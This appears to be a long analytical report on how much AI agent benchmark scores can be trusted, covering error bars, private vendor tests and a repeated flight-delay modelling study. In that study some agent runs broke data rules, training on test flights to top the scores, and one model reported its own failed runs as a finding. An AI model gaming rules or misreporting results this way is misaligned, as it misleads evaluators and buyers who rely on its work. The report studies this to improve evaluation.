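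The same reasoning applies to a claim that a fast model matches a reference model. The test has to rule out a shortfall as large as the margin, so *d* becomes the margin minus the true shortfall. With a margin of 5 points and *s* = 1.5, each agent needs 2 runs if the models are truly equal (*d* = 5), 9 if the fast model is 3 points worse (*d* = 2), and 36 if it is 4 points worse (*d* = 1).

These numbers hold only if the evaluator already knows *s*, and two runs are too few to establish it. They also apply only to these 500 tasks. The formula has no term for the choice of tasks, so with enough runs any difference would count as significant, no matter how much it depended on which tasks were in the benchmark.

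For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, only about a quarter of the variance in outcomes lies within tasks, and the rest comes from some tasks being harder than others. At a success rate of 63.5%, the total variance of one outcome is 0.635 × 0.365 = 0.232. The standard deviation between runs is 1.1 points, or 0.011, which over 500 tasks corresponds to a within-task variance of 500 × 0.011² = 0.061. This estimate is rough because it uses only ten run scores, but the pass@5 and pass^5 figures point to a similar share, about 28% if the chances of success across tasks follow a beta distribution.

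| Runs of Devstral-2 | 95% interval, same 500 tasks | 95% interval, other tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| 5 | ±1.0 | ±3.8 |
| 10 | ±0.7 | ±3.7 |
| 36 | ±0.4 | ±3.6 |

Thirty-five extra runs, or 17,500 attempts, take only 0.6 points off the second interval.

### The dispute over the right error bar

Researchers disagree about which of these two intervals to publish. Bjarnason and colleagues plan for the first, and the Terminal-Bench team publishes the same kind. Miller recommends treating the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population, which leads to the second. Wang agrees with Miller and calls the Terminal-Bench team's intervals incorrect. Wang considers error bars based on repeated runs sufficient only when the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test with public questions or an attempt to solve famous open problems.

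The best objection to the second interval is that nobody drew these tasks at random. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* acknowledges this about its own test, which used the newest problems on a programming website. It calls the larger population an idealisation and therefore reports both intervals. The objection applies equally to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 projects and exclude those that engineers judged unfair. It is a reason to think the second interval is too narrow as a guide to a buyer's own code, but it doesn't make the first interval any better for that purpose.

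The 12 projects make this concrete. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analysed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that differences between projects typically account for 3.4% of the variance in outcomes. This sounds negligible, but tasks from the same project share whatever makes it easy or hard, and each project supplies many of them. With *m* tasks per project and a share of *ρ*, the standard survey formula multiplies the variance by

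1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

If every project supplied about 42 tasks, the variance would be 2.4 times as large and the interval about 1.5 times as wide. For someone whose code comes from other projects, the interval for one run of Devstral-2 would widen from ±4.2 points to about ±6.5. The true figure is probably larger, because the projects differ greatly in size. Qiu also shows that much of the effect comes from some projects having harder tasks, and that the share varies from 0.7% to 7.3% for most submissions.

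The right interval depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether someone else could reproduce a score needs the interval for the same tasks, while a buyer should preferably have one that also allows for other projects.

Pooling all the attempts as if they were separate tasks answers neither question. It makes the interval for new tasks too narrow, as on Terminal-Bench, and in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* it also made the interval for the same tasks about twice as wide as it should be. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model gives exactly the same answers on every run. Extra runs then add no information, but with enough of them the pooled test can make a difference look as significant as the analyst likes.

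Repeated runs are worth far more than the Devstral-2 table suggests when two agents find the same tasks hard. A task-by-task comparison then cancels most of the error from the choice of tasks, leaving mainly run-to-run variation. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that had started from the same version of a model. The task-sampling error of the difference between them was about a sixth of the run-to-run error. With one attempt per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, too little to be significant. Averaging each model's results over five successive stages of training raised this to 3.5. A compressed copy of a reference model may resemble the original this closely, but a small model from another company probably won't, so its evaluator should measure the task-by-task correlation before paying for dozens of runs.

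### Better agents and scores near the ceiling

The standard deviations measured in the ten-run study may not apply to a current frontier model. The study's strongest agent solved about 64% of the tasks, while the best models at the time had already reached 80.9%. All three models in the study were open. Many commercial products shorten or summarise the agent's record as it grows, but neither harness in the study did.

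The variance of an outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), shrinks as the success rate approaches 100%. Wang also found that when two agents of similar strength each attempt every task once, the standard error of their difference, compared task by task, is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* tasks, the same as for a single score. The estimates in the last two columns of the next table use this rule. The other two columns assume that a quarter of the variance still lies within tasks, as it does for Devstral-2.

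| Success rate | SD between runs | Runs per agent to detect a 1-point gap on these tasks | Interval for a difference, one run each | Largest measured shortfall that shows a match within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63.5% | 1.1 points | 19 | ±4.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 80.9% | 0.9 | 13 | ±3.4 | about 1.5 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 4 | ±1.9 | 3.1 |

Detecting a gap of a given size therefore takes fewer runs when the agents are strong. But smaller gaps also matter for strong agents, because one percentage point is a fifth of all failures at a 95% success rate.

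High scores on this benchmark also depend increasingly on its faulty tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The name appears in GPT-5.2's written reasoning as part of a later version of Django. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, which is more than a 5-point margin.

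## Ultramarine 1 Flash and Composer: scores on a company's own tests

SWE-bench Verified lost its value partly because its tasks and solutions are public. A company can avoid this problem by writing its own tasks and keeping them private, but then outsiders can't repeat the test. Two companies use private tests to sell cheap models. Paper Instruments, which makes AI tools for office work, says its Ultramarine 1 Flash is in the same class as Claude Fable 5 at about a sixtieth of the cost. Cursor, which makes a coding program built around AI agents, sells the Composer line of fast coding models and tests them on tasks from its own program.

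### Why companies keep their tasks private

*Leakage*, also called contamination, happens when test tasks or their solutions end up in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from public websites that host benchmarks. K-Dense, which tests models on scientific work, keeps its K-Bench 01 tasks private to prevent leakage and because the tasks come from real users' requests.

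Private tasks can also resemble customers' work more closely. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor built its benchmark, CursorBench, after public scores stopped matching developers' reactions to new models. One task consists of an error report and the word "fix". *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that Cursor finds such tasks by tracing finished code back to the request that produced it. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* adds that Cursor regularly replaces the tasks and checks its results against live experiments with users.

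These are good reasons, but a private test can still favour its owner's model because the training data may come from the same source as the test. CursorBench uses real Cursor sessions, and Cursor's current product page, *Composer*, describes training Composer on users' interactions and releasing improved versions several times a day. Cursor has acknowledged a similar problem with Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI reportedly trained together with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). The tracking site LLM Reference (2026) notes that Cursor discloses a training-data advantage beside that model's scores.

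A company can also fit a model to a private test without training on it, by testing several versions and releasing the one that scores highest. If it tests ten equally good versions whose scores vary by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be 2.3 points too high on average. An outsider who sees only the final result can't tell how many versions the company tried.

### Ultramarine 1 Flash on PI Knowledge Work

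Paper Instruments made Ultramarine by giving GLM-5.3-Flash further training on synthetic tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. Its technical report of 14 October, Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), says that the model outscores Claude Fable 5 and comes within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 on an internal suite called PI Knowledge Work. The product page, Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash*, has a chart with 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, including these:

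| Model and reasoning setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 65.5 | $8.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 61.9 | $6.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 61.4 | $1.53 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 61.4 | $1.26 |
| Ultramarine 1 Flash, maximum | 59.3 | $0.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna, maximum | 58.3 | $0.11 |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum | 57.8 | $8.19 |

The choice of reference model and setting makes Ultramarine look better. Claude Fable 5 already had a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 6.2 points above Ultramarine. At its maximum setting, Claude Opus 5.5 costs 54 times as much as Ultramarine. At its high setting, it scores half a point lower but costs only 12 times as much as Ultramarine. GPT-6 Luna also scores above Claude Fable 5 and costs slightly less than Ultramarine.

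The chart's labels give no number of tasks, number of runs or error bars. We can still work out how many tasks the claims would need. Assume that scores vary from task to task by a standard deviation of 0.35, as they did for one agent on OSWorld 2.0, and treat the two models' results as separate samples:

| Claim | Measured difference | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ultramarine is better than Claude Fable 5 | +1.5 | about 4,200 |
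| It matches Claude Fable 5 within 5 points | +1.5 | about 220 |
| It matches Claude Opus 5.5 within 5 points | −2.6 | about 1,600 |

Comparing the models task by task would reduce these numbers, perhaps by half. A suite of ordinary size could therefore plausibly support the claim of a match with Claude Fable 5, but few agent benchmarks are large enough to support the other two claims.

Differences of two or three points on the chart may be noise. Scores fell in six of the 21 steps from one reasoning setting of a model to the next higher one shown. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 2.9 points lower at high than at medium. Extra reasoning can sometimes hurt performance, but chance likely explains at least some of these drops.

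Paper Instruments reports a correlation of 0.81 between the suite's scores and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside measure of general ability. This is evidence that the suite measures real ability, but it can't show which of two models with close scores is better. If the correlation covers the 40 results in the chart, a typical score is about 3 points from the value the index predicts, which is twice Ultramarine's lead over Claude Fable 5. A specialised model could also do unusually well on the suite without changing the overall correlation much.

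Scores also depend on how the grading criteria are worded, as an example in the Paper Instruments technical report shows. The company grades its training tasks with rubrics, lists of conditions that an answer either meets or doesn't. One task asks for advice on which forecast a board can approve now and which material still needs a lawyer's clearance. Of six sample answers, three are complete. Two of the complete answers fail a criterion that requires the phrase "sole forecast basis", while all six answers pass one that requires only "a useful forecast update". If the internal suite uses rubrics of this kind, an outsider would have to see some of them to judge whether its scores are fair. The harness matters as well, because a model trained in Feather, Paper Instruments' own harness, could have an advantage there over its rivals.

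The company also reports results on five public benchmarks, which outsiders can check more easily:

| Benchmark | Ultramarine | Claude Fable 5 | Difference | Ultramarine's gain over GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI Knowledge Work (internal) | 59.3 | 57.8 | +1.5 | +7.3 |
| JobBench | 62.9 | 57.4 | +5.5 | +6.6 |
| FrontierFinance | 53.3 | 49.2 | +4.1 | +2.6 |
| AutomationBench | 50.2 | 46.2 | +4.0 | +1.4 |
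| DiligenceBench | 50.6 | 52.9 | −2.3 | +2.4 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 57.0 | 63.6 | −6.6 | +4.2 |

Ultramarine leads Claude Fable 5 by an average of 0.9 points on the public benchmarks, so the internal result is consistent with them. But its gain over GLM-5.3-Flash is largest on the internal suite, at 7.3 points compared with an average of 3.4 elsewhere. That may be because the internal tasks resemble the training tasks more than the public ones do, but the gain on JobBench is almost as large, so this explanation is uncertain.

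Some of these benchmarks may be poor at detecting a weaker model. On AutomationBench, only 5.5 points separate the best of the seven models from the worst, and Ultramarine and four other cheaper models score above Claude Fable 5. Scores are much further apart on APEX-Agents 1.1, a test of professional work from the company Mercor, where Ultramarine trails by 6.6 points. Mercor (2026) revised that benchmark so that agents have to find some of the user's preferences in emails, spreadsheets and other files. Paper Instruments chose to train on tasks with fully stated requirements, because a vague request can have several correct answers. This difference may explain part of the gap, and it would matter to a buyer whose staff write vague requests.

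### Composer, from unnamed rivals to named ones

Cursor released the first Composer in October 2025. In its launch post, *Composer*, Cursor claimed "frontier coding results" on an early version of CursorBench, which used requests from its own engineers and researchers. The benchmark paired each request with a hand-curated optimal solution and measured both correctness and whether the new code matched the style of the existing code.

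Cursor grouped the reference models into classes and reported only the best score in each. "Fast Frontier" included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5, and "Best Open" included Qwen Coder and GLM 4.6. "Frontier 7/2025" was the best model available in July 2025. A footnote to the post says that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the "Best Frontier" class, both outperformed Composer, so Cursor's own test did not show Composer matching the strongest models of the day. Readers who wanted to repeat the comparison could not tell which model each score belonged to. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, noted on the day of the release that there was apparently no way to call the model directly, so outsiders could not easily test it in another harness.

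Cursor claimed that Composer generated text four times faster than similar models. It measured speed in tokens per second, adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Like Browser Use's model-only times, this figure excludes the time a task takes outside the model. If a slower model spends 60% of a task generating text and the rest waiting for searches and tests, generating the text four times faster makes the whole task only 1.8 times faster.

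Later versions build on an open Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, to which Cursor added large amounts of code and further training in simulated coding sessions, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The newest is Composer 2.5. SpaceX has since renamed the Cursor program Grok Build, as Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, reports, but the model keeps its name. Cursor now names its reference models and their reasoning settings:

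| Benchmark | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 63.2% | 61.6% default, 64.8% maximum | 59.2% default, 64.3% extra high |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |

On CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scores higher than both rivals at their default settings but lower than both at their highest. In a July copy of Cursor's results page, Composer 2.5 costs $0.55 per task, compared with $4.37 for GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, and Claude Fable 5 scores 72.9% at $18.02 per task. Cursor warns on the page that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, but doesn't give the number of tasks or runs there. With the measured shortfall of 1.1 points, a task-by-task comparison would need about 580 tasks to show that Composer 2.5 matches GPT-5.5 within 5 points.

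On the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, Composer 2.5 scores 13.4 points below GPT-5.5. The interval calculated earlier for that benchmark is about 7 points either way, so the gap is more than 5 points even at the low end. The comparison is uneven because Cursor took the rivals' public scores from their makers, who may have used other harnesses. Still, a buyer whose work resembles Terminal-Bench shouldn't rely on the CursorBench result.

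The price and speed claims also apply to different versions of the service. In fast mode, Cursor charges $3.00 per million input tokens and $15.00 per million output tokens, six times the standard rates. Cached input costs 2.5 times the standard rate. If the $0.55 per task is at standard rates, as seems likely, the same task would cost between about $1.40 and $3.30 in fast mode. GPT-5.5 at its default setting costs $2.22 per task, so Composer in fast mode may not be much cheaper, or cheaper at all.

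Independent tests support much of what Cursor says about its current model, Composer 2.5. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, second on both time and cost per task, and first on a set of hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Artificial Analysis says in a comment on Cursor's product page that the versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that ranked above it cost roughly 10 to 60 times as much. The tests measured Composer together with Cursor's harness, because the model is available only through Cursor.

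### Making a private score checkable

Companies could make such scores much easier to check without publishing their tasks:

- An outside tester could run the suite under a confidentiality agreement, using its own accounts for every model. The company would then be unable to choose the best of several runs.
- The company could release complete attempts by both models on a small sample of tasks, with the grading criteria, and retire those tasks afterwards. An outsider should choose the sample at random. If 10% of the grades are wrong, 30 attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one of the errors.
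- The results should give the exact version of each model, its reasoning setting, its harness and the date of the test. Without the version of the benchmark, even a correct score can mislead. The highest score that LLM Reference lists for CursorBench 4.0 is 60.4%, below the 63.2% that Composer 2.5 earned on version 3.1.
- The number of tasks and runs, together with an interval for the difference, would let readers apply the non-inferiority rule.
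- Before the test, the company could publish a digital fingerprint of the tasks and criteria, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. An auditor could later confirm that the company hadn't dropped tasks on which its model did badly.

Released attempts are useful even when the people who run a benchmark are careful. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two public leaderboards using only their published files. On one, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than an agent built for airline customer service on tasks that involve the database. The general agent often ended conversations in a way that never triggered the grader, so only about half of its attempts were graded and the rest counted as failures. When Liu graded the missing attempts under the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap closed. An error like this could go unnoticed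 for years in a private test, because the resulting scores look plausible.

### From a bare number to an outside reproduction

Some companies give outsiders far more detail to check than Cursor did in 2025. K-Dense says its private test had 1,602 runs, each graded by three language models that didn't know which model had produced the work. It also says that one judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was among the models being tested, and that this conflict of interest affected the results. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) gives the reasoning setting, number of repeats, standard error and cost for each model on several companies' benchmarks.

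The grades below run from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Grade | What supports the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A number, with no identifiable rival | Composer's 2025 results, set against classes of models |
| 2 | Named models and settings | Ultramarine on PI Knowledge Work |
| 3 | Also the number of runs, and the judges or standard errors | K-Dense's K-Bench 01; Noeri's results |
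| 4 | Attempts that outsiders can grade again | The leaderboard files that Liu audited |
| 5 | An outside test of the same model on other tasks | Artificial Analysis's tests of Composer 2.5 |
| 6 | An outside reproduction of the same test | Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, with 55.7% from Anthropic and 54.8% from XLANG Lab |

Yutori and Simular also reported their own scores on OSWorld 2.0, but the tasks are public, so anyone with enough money could repeat those tests. Leaderboards run by a benchmark's maintainers, such as OSWorld-Verified, fall between grades 4 and 6, depending on whether the maintainers ran the agent or reviewed someone else's records.

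An outside check doesn't make a score precise, as Holo3's result on OSWorld-Verified shows, and a self-reported score can be precise without one. On PRBench, Scale AI's test of finance and law, Noeri reports 66.0% for its own system and 55.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, with standard errors of 1.1 and 1.2 points. The interval for the lead runs from about 7 to 14 points, so Noeri's system is clearly ahead on this test if Noeri's testing can be trusted.

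## GLM-5.3 Flash against GLM-5.3: one job, repeated 52 times

Companies that publish scores from private tests rarely disclose how much those scores vary between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave several agents the same job dozens of times and released the score of every run. One comparison was between GLM-5.3 Flash, the cheap Z.ai model that scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 on Toolathlon, and the larger GLM-5.3, which costs about 15 times as much per run at list prices. The larger model was clearly better on average, but someone who ran each model once would often have seen Flash score higher.

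### A program that predicts late flights

The job is to improve a working program that predicts which US airline flights will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program uses XGBoost, a standard tool for making predictions from tables, to train a classifier on eight facts about each flight, such as the carrier, the route and the departure time. The agent can change the training code within the rules and run up to 40 counted experiments.

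The program trains on 100,000 flights from 2005, and the agent can test each version on another 100,000 from 2006. When the agent stops, the researchers run its final program on a *holdout* of a million flights from 2006 that the agent never saw.

The score is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that the classifier gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen late flight than to a randomly chosen on-time flight. Suppose two late flights have predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and two on-time flights have 0.5 and 0.2. The classifier correctly orders three of the four pairs of a late and an on-time flight, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The original program scores 0.7148 on the holdout.

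Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the job 52 times with each pairing of three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) and three models (GLM-5.3 Flash, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, another cheap model). The instructions, data and computing budget stayed the same. With a million flights in the holdout, scoring adds an error of only about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changes its score by about 0.0002. Two runs of the same agent differed by 0.0147 on average, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents did.

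Some runs tried less demanding methods. The runs that used less than a quarter of their computing budget still carried out all 40 experiments. Within each harness-model pair, runs that spent more computing time tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. This doesn't prove that forcing an agent to compute more would help.

### An average gap that single runs hide

The table gives the average AUC for both GLM models, leaving out runs that broke the data rules or whose final program didn't work. The last column shows how often Flash comes out ahead if one run of each model is picked at random.

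| Harness | GLM-5.3 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Flash ahead in single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7513 | 0.0152 | 0.0110 to 0.0193 | 15% |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7446 | 0.0067 | 0.0021 to 0.0113 | 33% |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7455 | 0.0055 | 0.0016 to 0.0094 | 35% |
| All three | 0.7380 | 0.7471 | 0.0091 | 0.0066 to 0.0115 | 28% |

The overall gap of 0.0091 is 7.1 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The two models ran a day apart, so a change at the company hosting them could have contributed. But a smaller same-day comparison found a similar gap of 0.0075, although that was only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

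The same gap of 0.0091 is hard to see in single runs because it is smaller than the variation between them. Scores from one pairing have a standard deviation of about 0.0105, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.0148. If scores were normally distributed, the weaker model would come out ahead about 27% of the time, close to the 28% observed. Averaging three runs of each model would lower that to about 14%, and averaging seven would lower it to about 5%. An evaluator would need about 21 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

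A company that runs such jobs thousands of times will get the average benefit of the larger model, even though nobody could identify that benefit in a single result. Two equally good models would each win half the time, so Flash's 28% win rate is not evidence that it matches GLM-5.3.

Whether Flash matches GLM-5.3 depends on the margin. Flash raised the AUC by 0.0232 over the original program, about 72% of GLM-5.3's improvement of 0.0323. If a team would accept losing half of GLM-5.3's improvement, the margin is about 0.016, and Flash passes the non-inferiority rule because the upper end of the overall interval is 0.0115. If the team would accept losing only a tenth, or 0.003, the whole interval lies beyond the margin, so Flash is worse by more than the team would accept.

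The harness can change this result. With the margin of 0.016, Flash passes in Hermes and OpenCode but not in pi, where the loss could be as large as 0.0193. Flash has its lowest average in pi, where GLM-5.3 has its highest. GLM-5.3's lead is 0.0097 larger in pi than in OpenCode, a difference of 3.3 standard errors that remains significant after correcting for comparing three pairs of harnesses. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka still call the pattern exploratory because they hadn't planned which harnesses to compare. A seller could also make the gap look smaller by testing each model in a different harness. Flash in OpenCode trails GLM-5.3 in Hermes by only 0.0046, less than a third of the gap in pi.

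A margin in AUC may also be the wrong one for the buyer. In the researchers' example, a team sees a million cases a month, of which one in a hundred is positive, and can review only some of them. If it can review 100,000 cases, a classifier with an AUC of 0.7695 catches 3,714 positives and one with an AUC of 0.7471 catches 3,462. If it can review only 5,000, the classifier with the higher AUC catches fewer positives, 562 against 603. Such a team should set its margin in positives caught at its own review capacity.

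### Three cheap attempts for the price of a fifth

Retrying a cheap model works well on this job because the agent's test flights are a reliable way to choose between attempts. An attempt that scores higher in the test flights nearly always scores higher on the holdout too, with a rank correlation of about 0.99 within each pairing.

The median AUC is 0.7385 for a single Flash attempt, 0.7473 for the best of three, and 0.7482 for a single GLM-5.3 attempt. The best of three Flash attempts comes within 0.001 of one GLM-5.3 attempt, and at list prices all three cost about $1.90, compared with $9.50 for the single GLM-5.3 attempt. A buyer who wants the best possible program can also retry GLM-5.3, whose best of three has a median of 0.7564.

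This method works for choosing a finished program but is a poor way to rank agents. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two harnesses on the same cheap model, averaging three runs of each, the weaker harness came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

### The seven highest scores broke the rules

Choosing the best attempt also increases the risk of choosing one that cheated. The study's main comparison of agents covers 312 runs with GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Ten of those runs broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. The best score overall was 0.8293, while the best from a run that followed the rules was 0.7695.

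Five of the ten programs added the 2006 test flights to their training data, although the rules permit training only on the 2005 file. The other five calculated statistics from the whole batch of flights they had to score, so the prediction for one flight depended on which others were in the batch. None of the agents had seen the holdout. The programs that trained on the test flights may have been better at predicting 2006 delays, because they had learned from flights from that year. But they didn't do the job as specified, and a company with a legal or practical reason for the rule couldn't use them.

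The few runs that broke the rules barely change the spread between the pairings' averages, but they can reverse a close ranking. On GLM-5.3 Flash, OpenCode leads Hermes by 0.0021 when only rule-abiding runs count. When all runs count, Hermes leads by 0.0010, because five of its 52 runs broke the rules.

Comparing best results is far more vulnerable to rule violations. About 3% of the 312 runs broke a rule. At that rate, a company has a 28% chance of getting at least one such run in ten, and about an 80% chance in 52. For Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash, the rate was almost 10%, which makes the chance about 64% in ten runs. If a company gets such a run and publishes its highest score, that score will probably come from the run that broke a rule. The larger model, GLM-5.3, was no safer. Eight of its 156 runs broke the rules, and another four delivered programs that failed when the researchers scored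 them.

An evaluator therefore has to reject rule-breaking runs before looking for the best one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced the use of test labels and batch statistics through every final program and read each suspicious case. A simpler check, flagging any run whose best test score is more than 0.03 above its holdout score, would have missed two programs that trained on the test flights and rejected two that followed the rules. An evaluator can more easily prevent the problem by keeping the test labels on a separate server that returns only a score, and by checking whether the prediction for one flight changes when the other flights in the batch change.

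### How much survived on the next year's flights

Both the test flights and the holdout come from 2006, so an agent could improve its score by fitting patterns specific to that year. The researchers ran the finished programs on a million flights from 2007 to find out how much of the improvement would carry over to another year.

| | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement over the original program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
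| GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |
| Typical standard deviation between runs | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three attempts | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |

Only a third of the improvement on 2006 flights carried over to 2007 flights. Of the 446 programs that followed the rules, 33 did worse on 2007 flights than the program the agents had started with, although all of them had beaten it on 2006 flights. The starting program scored slightly higher on 2007 flights than on 2006 flights, so the 2007 flights weren't harder to predict. The researchers did not test why the improvement shrank.

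The larger model's lead shrank by about the same proportion. It is still 3.8 standard errors from zero but is now less than half the standard deviation between runs. By the same calculation as before, Flash would come out ahead in about 38% of single-run comparisons, and an evaluator would need about 82 runs per model to detect the gap reliably. GLM-5.3's extra advantage in pi over OpenCode fell to 0.0023, which chance could easily explain.

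A team that set its margin at 0.005 AUC would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two years. Flash is worse by more than the margin on 2006 flights, but it matches GLM-5.3 on 2007 flights, where the interval for its shortfall runs from about 0.0013 to 0.0041. The 2007 result is more relevant to predicting future flights. However, the margin should probably be tighter for that year, because 0.005 is more than half of the improvement that was left.

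### Why the same job cost $0.08 or $1.86

The list-price ratio of about 15 between the two GLM models also doesn't reliably predict what a buyer would pay. The harness resends the whole history to the model at every step, so the 312 runs of the main comparison used 74 input tokens for every output token.

Providers make this cheaper with a *prompt cache*. When a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier calculations for that text and charge less for it. GLM-5.3, for example, costs $1.40 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.26 per million cached ones. The saving depends on how the harness builds its requests. If it changes something near the beginning, such as a date, the provider has to process everything after that point again.

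In a smaller part of the study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six harnesses with an older model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on the hosting service Ollama Cloud. Based on published prices and three runs per harness, the job cost an average of $0.08 per run in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. The service read 97% to 98% of pi's input from its cache, but 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. With pi's share of cached input, Claude Code would have cost about $0.20 per run. Caching therefore accounts for roughly a ninefold difference in cost, and Claude Code's higher token use accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.5.

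On the same service, Claude Code had 96% to 97% of its input cached with the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so it does not always lose the cache. The researchers didn't establish what caused the failure, but the failure evidently depended on the combination of harness, model and service. Costs also varied between identical runs, with three Hermes runs costing $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. HarnessTax had likewise found that harnesses affect cost much more than success.

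Caching could greatly change the price advantage of GLM-5.3 Flash. Suppose that both models read 6 million tokens, roughly what they read per run here, and that the cache supplies either 90% of the input or none. Flash costs $0.10 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.02 per million cached ones. Counting only input, GLM-5.3 then costs this many times as much as Flash:

| | GLM-5.3 with cache ($2.24) | GLM-5.3 without cache ($8.40) |
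|---|---|---|
| Flash with cache ($0.17) | 13 times | 50 times |
| Flash without cache ($0.60) | 4 times | 14 times |

List prices can give a cost ratio of 14 between GLM-5.3 and Flash, but a buyer whose harness loses the cache only with Flash would see a ratio of 4. The bill for a few trial runs is a better guide to cost than the price list, and three runs are enough to show a difference as large as the one between pi and Claude Code.

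### Hand-graded work at Epoch AI

All of these results come from one job, predicting flight delays, and repeating it can't show how GLM-5.3 Flash would compare with GLM-5.3 at fixing a website. The ten-run SWE-bench study covered 500 tasks but recorded only whether each attempt passed. The flight study gives more detail about a single job, and the sizes of the differences it found may not carry over to others. The job is also artificial as a forecast, because the data includes the time each flight actually left.

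Epoch AI did nearly the reverse, giving each model one attempt at each of a few very different jobs. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's own work, including graphic design, research planning and data centre analysis. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would receive. Graders compared the results with the standards Epoch AI sets for its staff.

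A score is the share of grading criteria that a model's work met, and only 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why 65%, the average for the two leading models, still counts as failure. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, and reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The work met many of the easier criteria, but a person would have had to find the mistake and repeat the experiment.

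*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, but on Epoch AI's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models also rated their own output above better human work, which is a good reason to have people grade the results.

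In the October results, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on the index, 169 to 166, but both averaged 65% on the work tasks. A small gap on a broad index is therefore weak evidence of whether two models will do a particular organisation's work equally well or one will do it better.

The 17-point gap is uncertain. If the November round also had 11 tasks with one attempt at each, the 95% interval would exclude zero only if the standard deviation of the gap across tasks were less than about 25 points. The gap also depends on the choice of tasks, because adding tasks that both models can do would bring their averages closer together. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

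Models can even rank in the opposite order on other professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did poorly at software engineering.

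## How to set up a comparison that could show a match

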